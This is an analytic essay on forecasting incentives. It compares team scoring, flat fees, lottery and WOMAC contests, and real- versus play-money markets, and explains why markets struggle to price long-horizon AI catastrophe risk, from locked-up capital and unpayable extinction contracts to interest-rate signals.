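The Good Judgment Project gave some forecasters a reason to help one another by putting them in teams that could share information and scoring each team on every question by the median of its members' Brier scores. If a team's five members score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 on the project's scale of 0 (best) to 2, the team scores 0.30. The best forecaster doesn't change that by improving her own score to 0.05, but if she shares evidence that improves each of the other four scores by 0.10, the team's score falls to 0.20. Because she is already better than the median,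 she can improve the team's score only by helping others. She has less reason to help the weakest member, because improving 0.50 to 0.40 would not change the median.

The project paid forecasters for participating, regardless of their accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues report that anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate worth $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones, plus another $100 if they returned. Accuracy brought status instead. Leaderboards showed the top 50 individuals and the teams, and the top 2% of each group became superforecasters the following season and had their travel to a workshop paid for.

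Promotion depended on individual rank, so a forecaster still had some reason to withhold evidence, even from her teammates. But in the fourth season, 430 ordinary forecasters worked in teams, so a member of a team of 15 who shared evidence would have helped only 14 of her 429 rivals, and she would have improved her team's score. She had no such reason to help other teams. The rule therefore encouraged people to explain their reasoning to teammates, but a minister would have seen the explanations only if the organisers passed them on.

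The Good Judgment project also removed a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip any question on which she expects to score worse than her average so far. If her average is 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, she should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. The expert panel's 62% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is well inside this range. When a Good Judgment forecaster skipped a question, the project gave her the average score of the active forecasters in her group, so she couldn't improve her standing just by skipping questions that everyone found hard.

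### Flat fees

An expert who receives a flat fee loses no money by sharing, because she earns the same however accurate the other panel members become. She also earns the same however accurate she is. If a panel pays $100 for a completed survey, someone who spends ten minutes on it earns 18 times as much per hour as someone who spends three hours reading the evidence. The organisers can require a written rationale before they pay, but the fee gives the expert no reason to write more than they will accept.

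Experts may still work hard out of interest or professional pride. The Good Judgment Project's gift certificates were close to a flat fee, and its forecasters took about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they could begin. But the project also offered leaderboards and promotion, so we can't tell from it what a flat fee achieves alone. For the 2050 question, a flat fee is one of the few practical choices, since a payment based on the outcome might not arrive for 24 years.

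### Can a contest reward honesty?

Organisers like to offer one large prize because it attracts attention and is easy to pay. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, such a contest cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. For any fixed set of rivals' forecasts, a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many patterns of winning and losing, so some different reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning.

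Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. On a single question with *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score can be 1 minus the Brier score on the scale of 0 to 1. Her chance rises in step with a proper score, and she cannot influence the others' scores by changing her own report, so she does best by reporting her true belief.

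ELF rewards honest forecasts but not explanations. Suppose a forecaster believes 80% and her only rival says 60%. She expects a 52% chance of winning. If sharing her reasons first persuades him to say 75%, her chance falls to 50.1%, which removes nearly all of her small advantage. The incentive to be accurate is also weak in a large contest, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance.

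Witkowski and colleagues also designed a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. But their proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy requires forecasters to believe that information about one question has no bearing on the others, which someone forecasting several AI disasters would rarely believe.

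The lotteries also need many questions to find the best forecaster. The number of questions required grows faster than the number of forecasters, whereas in an ordinary contest with honest entrants it grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), by Rafael Frongillo and colleagues, proposes a compromise that needs about as few questions as the ordinary contest. It adds some randomness to the choice of winner and guarantees only approximate truthfulness, meaning that a forecaster whose report is further than a set distance from her belief could always do better with a different report. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either design, and suggest that organisers dislike choosing winners at random.

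Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that having many questions does not always make forecasters honest in ordinary contests, though many researchers had assumed it would. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 32 independent events has a 90% chance of happening, while all the others know nothing and say 50%. She is more likely to win if she says 70% every time than if she says 90%, because the others then beat her only when fewer than 60% of the events happen, rather than fewer than 70%. But saying 70% worsens her expected score and, by the binomial formula, raises her chance of winning only from about 99.92% to more than 99.99%, so even a slight preference for accuracy should keep her honest.

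Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will report almost exactly what they believe if both think they have a real chance of winning and each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts. A forecaster's chance of winning then rises roughly in line with her score, so she tries to maximise the score. More questions strengthen this effect, but they also help the better forecaster pull ahead, and then the conditions no longer hold. They expect exaggeration to return with more than two strong competitors, because each must beat the best score among all the others. They have not proved this, but it fits the behaviour of contest winners such as Landgraf. The researchers suggest showing less on leaderboards, so that people do not know they are far ahead or behind.

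Srinivasan and colleagues tried to reduce the role of luck in choosing a winner. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Their mechanism, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), instead compares her forecast with the average forecast of her most accurate peers. If that average is 4%, her squared error is only 0.0004. They tested WOMAC on two past competitions, with 1,683 and 304 forecasters. They scored people on between 5 and 40 questions and then checked their accuracy on ten others, using 150 random selections for each number of questions. WOMAC scores predicted that accuracy better than ordinary scores did.

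The people in these competitions had not entered under WOMAC's rules, so the tests cannot show whether WOMAC would make them more honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium if organisers score people against the true probabilities. But no organiser knows the true probabilities, and the proof does not extend to WOMAC itself. They also assume that forecasters' errors are independent, which is less plausible once people read one another's comments. If a persuasive but false comment misleads the most accurate forecasters, the average moves with them, and someone who rightly rejects the comment scores worse.

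Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying each forecaster for the accuracy of the aggregate as well as for her own. She would then gain by sharing evidence that improves other people's forecasts. This works only if the sponsor pays her directly according to the combined score, which means the sponsor can't know the total cost in advance. If the sponsor instead uses the scores to divide a fixed prize pool, her rivals' gains reduce her share, and she again has a reason to withhold evidence.

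### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What is paid for | Incentive strength | Incentive to share | What gets written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Trading at a better price than others | Strong with large cash stakes | Negative before a trade; afterwards, positive for one-sided arguments | Prices and optional comments |
| Prizes for top ranks | Finishing ahead of rivals | Strong for those near a prize, but partly rewards exaggeration | Negative | Probabilities and few comments |
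| Metaculus tournament | Squared total of peer scores; in some contests, good comments | Strong for the leaders, weak for most others | Negative until scoring ends, partly offset by comment prizes | Probabilities and optional comments |
| Good Judgment teams | Taking part; status for accurate individuals and teams | No cash for accuracy, but promotion for the top 2% | Positive within a team, negative between teams | Probabilities and messages between teammates |
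| Expert panel with a flat fee | Completing the survey | None in cash | Neutral | Probabilities and any rationale the organisers require |
| ELF lottery | A better score than the others' average | Weak in a large contest | Negative | Probabilities |
| WOMAC | Forecasts close to those of the most accurate peers | Strong for those near a prize | Uncertain: helps rivals but may move the average towards the sharer's forecast | Probabilities |

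## Does stronger money buy better forecasts?

A sponsor who rewards accuracy strongly usually gets fewer explanations, which may be acceptable if the forecasts improve. Researchers have looked for such an improvement in forecasts of elections, wars, sport and interest rates, where questions resolve soon enough to score. But many of the best-known tests compared two formats, markets and tournaments, without varying the stakes, so they can't show whether money helps.

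### Markets against polls, with no cash at stake

Over two seasons, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to order-book markets or to prediction polls, which they answered alone or in teams. Together they forecast 261 geopolitical events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) found that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls were more accurate than the market only when the researchers combined the forecasts more carefully.

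They gave less weight to old forecasts, which miss recent news, and more weight to people with accurate records. Then they moved the average away from 50%. The project's formula for this is

*p*^*a* ÷ (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

where *p* is the average and *a* is a number greater than 1. Each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and is right to be cautious, but the group has seen more of it and can afford to be more confident. With *a* at 1.5, the value the project used for ordinary teams in its fourth season, 70% becomes 78%.

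In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, said the polls had 10% to 20% less error than the markets. About twenty resolved questions were enough to show whose forecasts deserved more weight. People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who rated themselves modestly. This is a problem for markets because traders have to judge their own expertise when deciding how much to bet.

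The polls had their biggest advantage early in long questions, and they were competing against order books, a weak kind of market. In the third season the project also ran LMSR markets, which have an automated market maker, and randomly assigned traders to one kind or the other. Atanasov and colleagues report that over 147 questions the LMSR markets had an error score of 0.211 and the order books 0.245, on a scale of 0 to 2. The LMSR markets' error was therefore 14% lower, although the project didn't offer traders more money. The order books did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life, when a trader might find nobody to trade with.

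The fourth season allowed a fairer comparison between LMSR markets and team polls. It also separated superforecasters from everyone else. The scores below cover 136 questions on the same scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted aggregate | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls scored better in both columns, but by an average of only 0.015. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Among superforecasters, most of the gap arose because market prices were too close to 50%. When Atanasov and colleagues moved those prices away from 50% with the same formula, using a setting they could have chosen in advance from the previous season, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

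None of these experiments tested cash stakes. The traders bet play money, and participants' gift certificates did not depend on accuracy. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders might have improved the markets.

### Choosing the people

Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the score by 0.045, even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. This improvement was three times the difference between the formats and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues also took a simple average of forecasts from only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people. The average score over ten such draws was 0.176. All ten draws beat the 430 ordinary forecasters, even when the project's best algorithm was applied to the larger group's forecasts.

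The superforecasters were better than the others at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. They were no better calibrated, since events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time in both groups. Discrimination matters to a minister because a forecaster who gives every threat its historical average can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell her which threat to prepare for.

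Factors other than skill may help explain the gap. The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to markets or polls, but many superforecasters could choose, and most of those chose polls. Superforecasters also had at least one season of practice and a title to live up to. In the third season, returning superforecasters scored better than newly promoted ones, which may be because they had more practice or because the less committed had left. A sponsor who recruits people with good records gets all these advantages together, so she may not need to separate them. But she should not expect the same improvement from just giving the title to people without such records.

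Identifying skilled forecasters takes many resolved questions. Among ordinary forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, the correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ranks never changed, and 0 that they were unrelated.) Market earnings are a noisier measure of skill because one large bet can determine how a trader ranks for the season. But traders who reached the top 2% did as well as other newly promoted superforecasters when the project moved them into polls. So top market ranks can help identify skilled forecasters, even if differences in the middle ranks mean little.

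### What traders believe and what they pay

A market price may leave out part of what its traders think. In one of the Good Judgment order-book markets, 535 traders had to state their own probability estimate before placing each order. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) used these estimates in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* to compare market prices with a poll of the same people, at the same moment and with the same information.

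On 113 yes-or-no questions, the prices scored 0.227 on the scale of 0 to 2, and a simple average of the stated beliefs scored 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the beliefs improved their score to 0.249. Then giving more weight to traders with good records improved it to 0.217, and moving the result away from 50% improved it to 0.210, slightly better than the prices, though the difference could be due to chance. An average of prices and beliefs also scored 0.210, and its advantage over the prices was consistent enough across questions that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

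In theory, the beliefs should have added nothing, since anyone who knew more than the price reflected could have made money by trading. But an order reveals less than a probability does. Someone who buys at $52 probably thinks the share is worth more than that, but the price may be the same whether she believes 55% or 90%. Orders can even point the wrong way, since in 16% of them traders bought above their own stated probability or sold below it, often to close an earlier bet. Dana and colleagues found that the extra information did not come from traders who had found nobody to trade with, but they could not establish what it was.

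The beliefs were most useful long before a question resolved. In the first half of the time a question was open, they scored better than the prices, at 0.232 against 0.271, while in the second half the prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. An operator who asked for beliefs only in a question's first 30 days would have obtained about half of the improvement. Asking for beliefs is a cheap addition to a market, but it worked in one where nobody's pay depended on profit. Dana and colleagues warn that stated beliefs may be less useful when people have a reason to misreport them. A trader with $50,000 at stake would have such a reason if others could see her answer before she finished buying.

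### Real money against play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two betting websites on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. On TradeSports people bet their own money, about $7,500 per contract on average. On NewsFutures they bet play money, which the richest players could use to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. On average, the losing team had been given a 43.9% chance of winning on TradeSports and 43.6% on NewsFutures. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a contest with 1,947 people, and after 14 weeks NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports 12th.

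The same data were enough to show that NewsFutures did better than the contestants' average forecast, which was close behind, so the tie was not simply the result of a weak test. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Cash gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives influence to anyone who arrives rich. On NewsFutures the only way to become rich was to forecast well, and a few players had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance. Emile Servan-Schreiber co-founded NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the answer. The two sites also had different traders as well as different currencies.

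Real money may also do little to improve football forecasts, because newspapers and broadcasters already publish almost everything a bettor could want to know. In Goel, Reeves and colleagues' *Prediction Without Markets*, the Las Vegas betting market predicted football results only 3% more accurately than a simple statistical model and 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. On other subjects the results are mixed. Luckner (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, cites a later comparison in which the real-money site TradeSports was significantly more accurate than the play-money site NewsFutures on events outside sport. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) reports no significant difference between a real-money and a play-money market on the box-office takings of 19 films, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

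When a study compares two websites, something other than the money may explain the result. Deimer and Poblete (2010), in *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets*, analysed 44,169 observations of trading on iPredict, an exchange that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all contracts, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two kinds of contract had covered different events, however, and on the same events real money was significantly more accurate. A different mix of questions can therefore easily reverse a result. The same-event comparison is some of the best evidence for real money, although traders still chose which kind of contract to trade.

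Luckner varied the pay itself. Sixty students in Karlsruhe, in three separate groups of 20, traded on the last 20 matches of the 2006 football World Cup. Average pay was €50 in every group, but the rules differed:

- One group received a flat €50 each.
- Another was paid in proportion to the final value of each student's holdings, which is closest to a real-money market.
- In the remaining group, the top three traders received €500, €300 and €200, and the others nothing.

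Pay in proportion to holdings produced the worst forecasts, although Luckner had expected it to produce the best. The outcome with the highest price happened in 4 of the 20 matches, compared with 7 in the flat-fee group and 9 in the group with prizes. Students paid in proportion to their holdings could lose money with every trade, which seems to have made them too cautious to buy. Each match had three possible outcomes, and buying one share of each guaranteed a payout of 100, so the three prices should have added up to about 100, but in this group their sum averaged 53.

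The experiment is too small to show that prizes beat proportional pay, since one group of 20 people set all the prices under each rule. The proportional group's low prices also exaggerate its failure. The price of the outcome that happened averaged 27 in that group and 52 in the prize group, but scaling the proportional group's prices up to total 100 would raise the 27 to roughly 50. The experiment does show that stronger incentives can change how much risk people will take as well as how hard they think. Luckner notes that a public market would attract people who like risk, and it might then work much better.

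### A betting limit and a presidential election

The US exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which weakens the incentive to be accurate. In 2024, a trader who believed Donald Trump had a 60% chance of winning and could buy shares at 53 cents could have spent at most $850, on about 1,600 shares, for an expected gain of $112 before fees. She could have bet far more on Kalshi or Polymarket.

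Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored the daily forecasts for the last month of that election on a scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better. The four markets without PredictIt's limit scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three statistical models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This ranking fits the idea that more money makes forecasts more accurate, but it rests on one outcome. The unrestricted markets gave Trump an average of 57% to 60%, PredictIt gave him 53%, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. Since Trump won, the forecasts that gave him the highest probability scored best. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have ranked in the reverse order.

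Other contests add only a little evidence. Kalshi beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were far from independent tests. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the FiveThirtyEight model 0.094, which is nearly a tie. PredictIt was also close to Kalshi in the few other races it covered, scoring 0.193 against 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate races. If PredictIt's betting limit did much harm to its accuracy, those gaps should have been larger.

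Kalshi did badly where little money was bet. Six days before the election, it opened markets on 24 seats in the House of Representatives. They attracted a total of $236,000, compared with $168 million for its two main presidential contracts. Kalshi's forecasts for these seats were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's, scoring 0.241 against 0.192. Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked. The markets were also new, and Crane and Strumpf say they cannot rule out that Kalshi's poor result that week was a fluke.

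Their data on individual traders are more informative about how money affects a price. On Kalshi, people who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which candidate they bet on was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. On PredictIt in 2016, where nobody could bet much, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%. Crane and Strumpf conclude that a betting limit stops profit-seekers from outweighing people who bet on the candidate they like. This explanation is plausible, although the two elections differed in other ways and the exchanges supplied the data. It also means that money may improve a price by changing whose opinions count most, even if it makes nobody think harder.

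### Cash markets on disease

A real-money market can do worse than a forecast that anyone could produce from public data in a few minutes, as Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found for Polymarket in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*. In 16 weekly markets on US hospital admissions for influenza, Polymarket's prices ranked in the bottom quarter of the forecasts that research groups submitted to FluSight, a forecasting project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FluSight also publishes an aggregate of these forecasts. The mixture of that aggregate and the market with the best Brier score gave the market zero weight.

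For measles, a standard statistical model that used only past case counts did better than Polymarket in every month from January to April 2026. Polymarket's traders had access to the same counts, as well as news reports and anything else they chose to read.

Some of the prices were plainly wrong. The influenza contracts were on the season's cumulative total, which cannot fall, yet in the first market traders gave a probability of almost 8% to totals lower than the number already reported. Betting against those totals carried almost no risk, but in a market with $15,000 to $25,000 of bets a week, the possible profit may have been too small to attract anyone. Dudley and Magdaleno also suspect that few of the traders knew much epidemiology. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they come from one platform and one season.

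This is a more worrying precedent for AI risk than the presidential election. The small cash market did poorly even though disease forecasting has public data, established models and answers within weeks. A market on whether AI will cause a disaster at a power company would have none of these advantages and might not attract any more money.

### Tests by interested parties

Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts, tested Polymarket's claim to be the most accurate source, using 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski reports that the company's superforecasters did better on 76% of days and that Polymarket's Brier score was about 24% worse. The comparison has real strengths, because it used identical questions and covered every meeting for which both had forecasts. But Karvetski works for the company, reports no test of whether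 chance could explain the gap, and chose a subject on which the superforecasters already had a strong record. The comparison also sets selected professionals against an open crowd, so the gap may be due more to who made the forecasts than to whether they bet money on them.

Hypermind runs play-money markets and shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), by Servan-Schreiber, a co-founder of NewsFutures, examined the 1,141 markets Hypermind had resolved since 2014. The prizes came to €72,000, or about €63 per market. On a scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better, Hypermind scored 0.119. Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151 after an adjustment for the mix of topics. The three sites asked different questions over different periods, and a site can score well by asking easy ones, so Servan-Schreiber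 claims only that the three are roughly equal. Hypermind never replaces the play money that traders lose, so people who forecast badly soon lose their influence, much as they would in a cash market.

Metaculus and Manifold can be compared more closely because a bot copied questions from one to the other. A Metaculus employee scored both sites on 64 of these questions, and Metaculus got 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107 on the scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better. The difference was too consistent to be luck, with Metaculus ahead on 48 questions. But the Metaculus questions had usually attracted many more forecasters, and the bot's operator had chosen which ones to copy. Neither site uses cash stakes, so this comparison also tests format and participation.

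### What extra money can buy

Cash can improve a forecast by attracting better people, giving them more influence, making it easier to find someone to trade with, or making everyone work harder. The Good Judgment Project achieved most of this without cash stakes by choosing skilled people, using an automated market maker and weighting forecasts carefully. A sponsor with a limited budget could take all of these steps before offering a large prize.

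A busy market is not necessarily an accurate one. Dana and colleagues cite research on TradeSports by Paul Tetlock, a finance professor at Columbia, which found that markets with more liquidity sometimes attracted naive traders just as important news arrived, and that prices then moved further from their proper value. Kalshi's small House markets and Polymarket's disease markets show that a little cash does not guarantee accuracy, but they don't show how much would be enough, because the larger markets also had better-informed traders and more public attention.

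The best argument for strong financial stakes is that they can pay for information that is expensive to find. The football results suggest that cash adds little when the facts are already in the newspapers, while iPredict suggests that it can add something on other subjects. Many facts about AI risk are expensive to find. Suppose an engineer could learn whether grid operators have fixed a dangerous flaw in their software, but the investigation would cost her $5,000. She would not do it for the $112 a trader might have expected to make on PredictIt, or for a market with $20,000 of bets a week, unless a sponsor added a subsidy large enough to repay her. With that subsidy, she might well find the answer, but she would want to keep it secret until she had finished trading so that she could recover her $5,000.

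## What goes wrong when AI risk is priced with real money

The engineer could earn back her $5,000 only in a well-funded market on dangers to the power grid, but most AI contracts on the big real-money exchanges cover other topics.

### What trades now

Between November 2022 and April 2026, Polymarket hosted about 1.01 million ordinary yes-or-no markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) classifies 483,663 of them as sport and 3,969, or 0.4%, as science and technology. Asterisk (2026) counted $25 million in AI bets, all on which laboratory would lead. One Kalshi series, "Best AIs this week?", resolves within days based on Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. Traders also bet on when OpenAI will release products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. None of these contracts pays out if AI harms anyone. The many contracts that do are on Manifold, where traders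 bet play money.

The exchanges do host markets on other dangers. Asterisk counted 2,821 that track risks, with $3.8 billion in bets, and 199 of these are daily or weekly markets on armed conflicts. But a story has to be big news before it attracts enough traders, so Asterisk found evidence that markets monitor known risks but none that they detect new ones. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which drew an average of only $8,000 each. Asterisk also found that more heavily traded markets were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, so low volume may matter more for AI risk than for sport.

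Astral Codex Ten lists questions that important disagreements depend on but the exchanges don't offer, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race. Many would take years to resolve, or are hard to resolve at all. Exchanges have little reason to list them while bettors prefer football, and even a sponsor who paid for the listing would face several problems.

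### Money tied up until 2050

Suppose an exchange opens a market on whether AI will cause a disaster by the end of 2050, and everyone agrees with the expert panel's 62%. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the disaster happens and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays nothing on shares. At 4%, $1 grows to $2.56 in 24 years, so a certain payment of $1 in 2050 is worth 39 cents today. The shares are therefore worth

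"Yes": 0.62 × 39 = 24 cents

"No": 0.38 × 39 = 15 cents.

Suppose every trader believes "Yes" has a 62% chance, so a share that pays $1 in 2050 if the answer is "Yes" pays 62 cents on average. Nobody will buy it at 40 cents, even though that is 22 cents below the average payout, because 40 cents in savings would grow to $1.03 by then. Traders will buy "Yes" only below 24 cents. They will buy "No" only below 15 cents, which means when "Yes" costs more than 85 cents. At any price in between, nobody has a reason to put in new money and correct the price. A minister could therefore find the market at 30% or at 80%, even though all the traders agree on the probability.

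The problem is just as bad for unlikely events. If everyone thinks a disaster has a 2% chance of happening by 2050, "Yes" is worth less than a cent today and "No" about 38 cents, so a "Yes" price of 10 or 50 cents could last for years.

Within this range, prices probably drift towards 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains why with a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. Suppose a "Yes" share is worth 20 cents. A trader who buys it at 18 cents gains 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If it is priced at 22 cents, she has to pay 78 cents for a "No" share worth 80, a gain of less than 3%. Traders therefore have much less reason to correct the price of an unlikely event when it is too high than when it is too low. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade and found that prices were fairly accurate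 close to resolution, but further ahead they were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on shares. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, at 4.05%, and now pays 3.50% to eligible users in the United States who keep an average of at least $250 in their accounts. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026 there were 13 of these, all on elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* points out that holders of other shares earn no interest.

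Kalshi's rate would greatly narrow the range in the 2050 example. The trader would lose only half a percentage point a year by holding shares, so she would buy "Yes" below about 55 cents and "No" once "Yes" passed about 66. But if she could expect 7% a year from the stock market, the range would still run from about 27 to 83 cents. An exchange could address this by letting traders stake shares in a stock-market fund instead of cash. She also has no guarantee that the exchange will pay the same rate in 2040, since both Kalshi and Polymarket can change their rates at any time.

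Nobody can yet measure from market records how well interest works, because too few long markets have opened and resolved since the exchanges introduced it. Maresca instead had language models trade in markets lasting four days or two years, with or without interest, and knew the true probability in each. The models put 75% of their wealth into shares in the four-day markets. In the two-year markets they put in 17% without interest and 62% with it. Interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait.

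The longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points to begin with, while an extension of Antweiler's model predicts about 6 points and Page and Clemen measured between 4.7 and 10.9. Maresca concludes that earlier researchers may have overstated the problem. That is plausible for a two-year market, where a trader loses interest worth about 8% of her stake at 4% a year, but over 24 years the lost interest is worth 156% of her stake. Maresca also acknowledges that language models may trade more rationally than people.

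### Contracts that cannot pay out

If AI kills everyone, nobody can spend the winnings from a "Yes" share on human extinction. So a trader who thinks extinction has a 30% chance will pay nothing for "Yes", while "No" pays $1 in every future where she could spend the money. If shares earned full interest, every trader would sell "Yes" at any price above zero, and the price would end up near zero whether traders believed the probability was 1% or 90%.

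If a market pays no interest on stakes, the two problems combine. A "No" share that is certain to pay $1 in 2050 is worth only 39 cents today, so nobody would correct a "Yes" price between zero and 61 cents. A reader would learn nothing about the danger from a price in that range.

The 2050 question avoids this problem because nearly every trader would survive a disaster that barely met its thresholds. A disaster that closed the exchange or destroyed the value of money would fall between the two cases, and the worse it was, the more the price would understate its probability. If traders gave such a disaster a 10% chance and thought they could collect in half the cases where it happened, "Yes" would trade at about 5%, even with full interest.

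One reply is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can enjoy the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan collects only in a world where money is still useful. To someone who discounts the future at 2% a year above inflation, a certain $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. If *q* is the probability that the world ends first, the expected repayment was worth

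$155 × (1 − *q*),

which equals $100 when *q* is 35%. The bet therefore suits a borrower who puts the risk above roughly 35% and a lender who puts it below.

Such a bet requires the lender to trust that the borrower will still have the money at the end, although a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save it. Exchanges normally solve this by holding the money, as Polymarket does with the dollar that backs each pair of "Yes" and "No" shares. But if the borrower had to deposit $200 to receive $100, she would have less to spend before the catastrophe, and the bet would lose its purpose. Bets repaid later therefore work for small sums between people who know each other, but are hard to turn into a public price.

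Another option is to trade contracts on smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that costs $1 billion. Traders can collect on these contracts, which can resolve within a few years. But someone still has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the smaller event happens. Suppose traders put the chance of the cyberattack at 40%. If 1% of such attacks lead to a catastrophe, the risk from this route is 0.4 percentage points, and if 20% do, it is 8. No market can estimate that second probability, because a contract on it would pay out only after the catastrophe. The smaller event might also reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. A minister who uses these contracts therefore needs an argument linking the smaller event to a catastrophe, or a method such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled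 group's forecasts.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using a market that already exists and is far larger than any betting exchange. Their *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* starts from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years gains nothing from saving for her old age, and someone who expects AI to make her very rich has little need to. Both would rather spend now, so lenders have to offer them more to save. A standard formula in economics for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

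*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of spending and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Expecting either extinction or explosive growth raises *r*. The pessimist doesn't need to collect anything after the end of the world, because she can borrow and spend beforehand.

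Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023. They concluded from low long-term real interest rates that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years. They supported the theory with data in which higher real rates tend to precede faster growth.

The formula also shows why interest rates are hard to use as a signal of extinction risk. A 20% chance spread evenly over 24 years is about 0.9% a year, so it would raise the interest rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. Changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily hide a movement of that size. Expected growth has a much larger effect. If *σ* is 1 and people come to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the rate rises by 8 percentage points. A minister who saw rates jump would not know whether investors expected prosperity or disaster, which would require opposite policies.

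Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down instead of up. A small group of well-informed pessimists could not correct the rate, because banks limit how much they lend to each person. If they bet on rates rising, they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while there was still time to spend the money. So low interest rates are better evidence of what most investors believe than of what the best-informed people know.

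### Arguments over what happened

A trader can correctly predict an event and still lose money if the exchange rules that it doesn't count. Suppose a contract pays out if there is an "AI-driven" disaster. Traders see a 40% chance of a disaster in which AI plays a part, and think the exchange would rule three out of four such disasters "AI-driven". "Yes" should then trade at about 30%. A minister who sees only that price can't tell how likely traders think a disaster is, because the price also reflects their doubts about the ruling.

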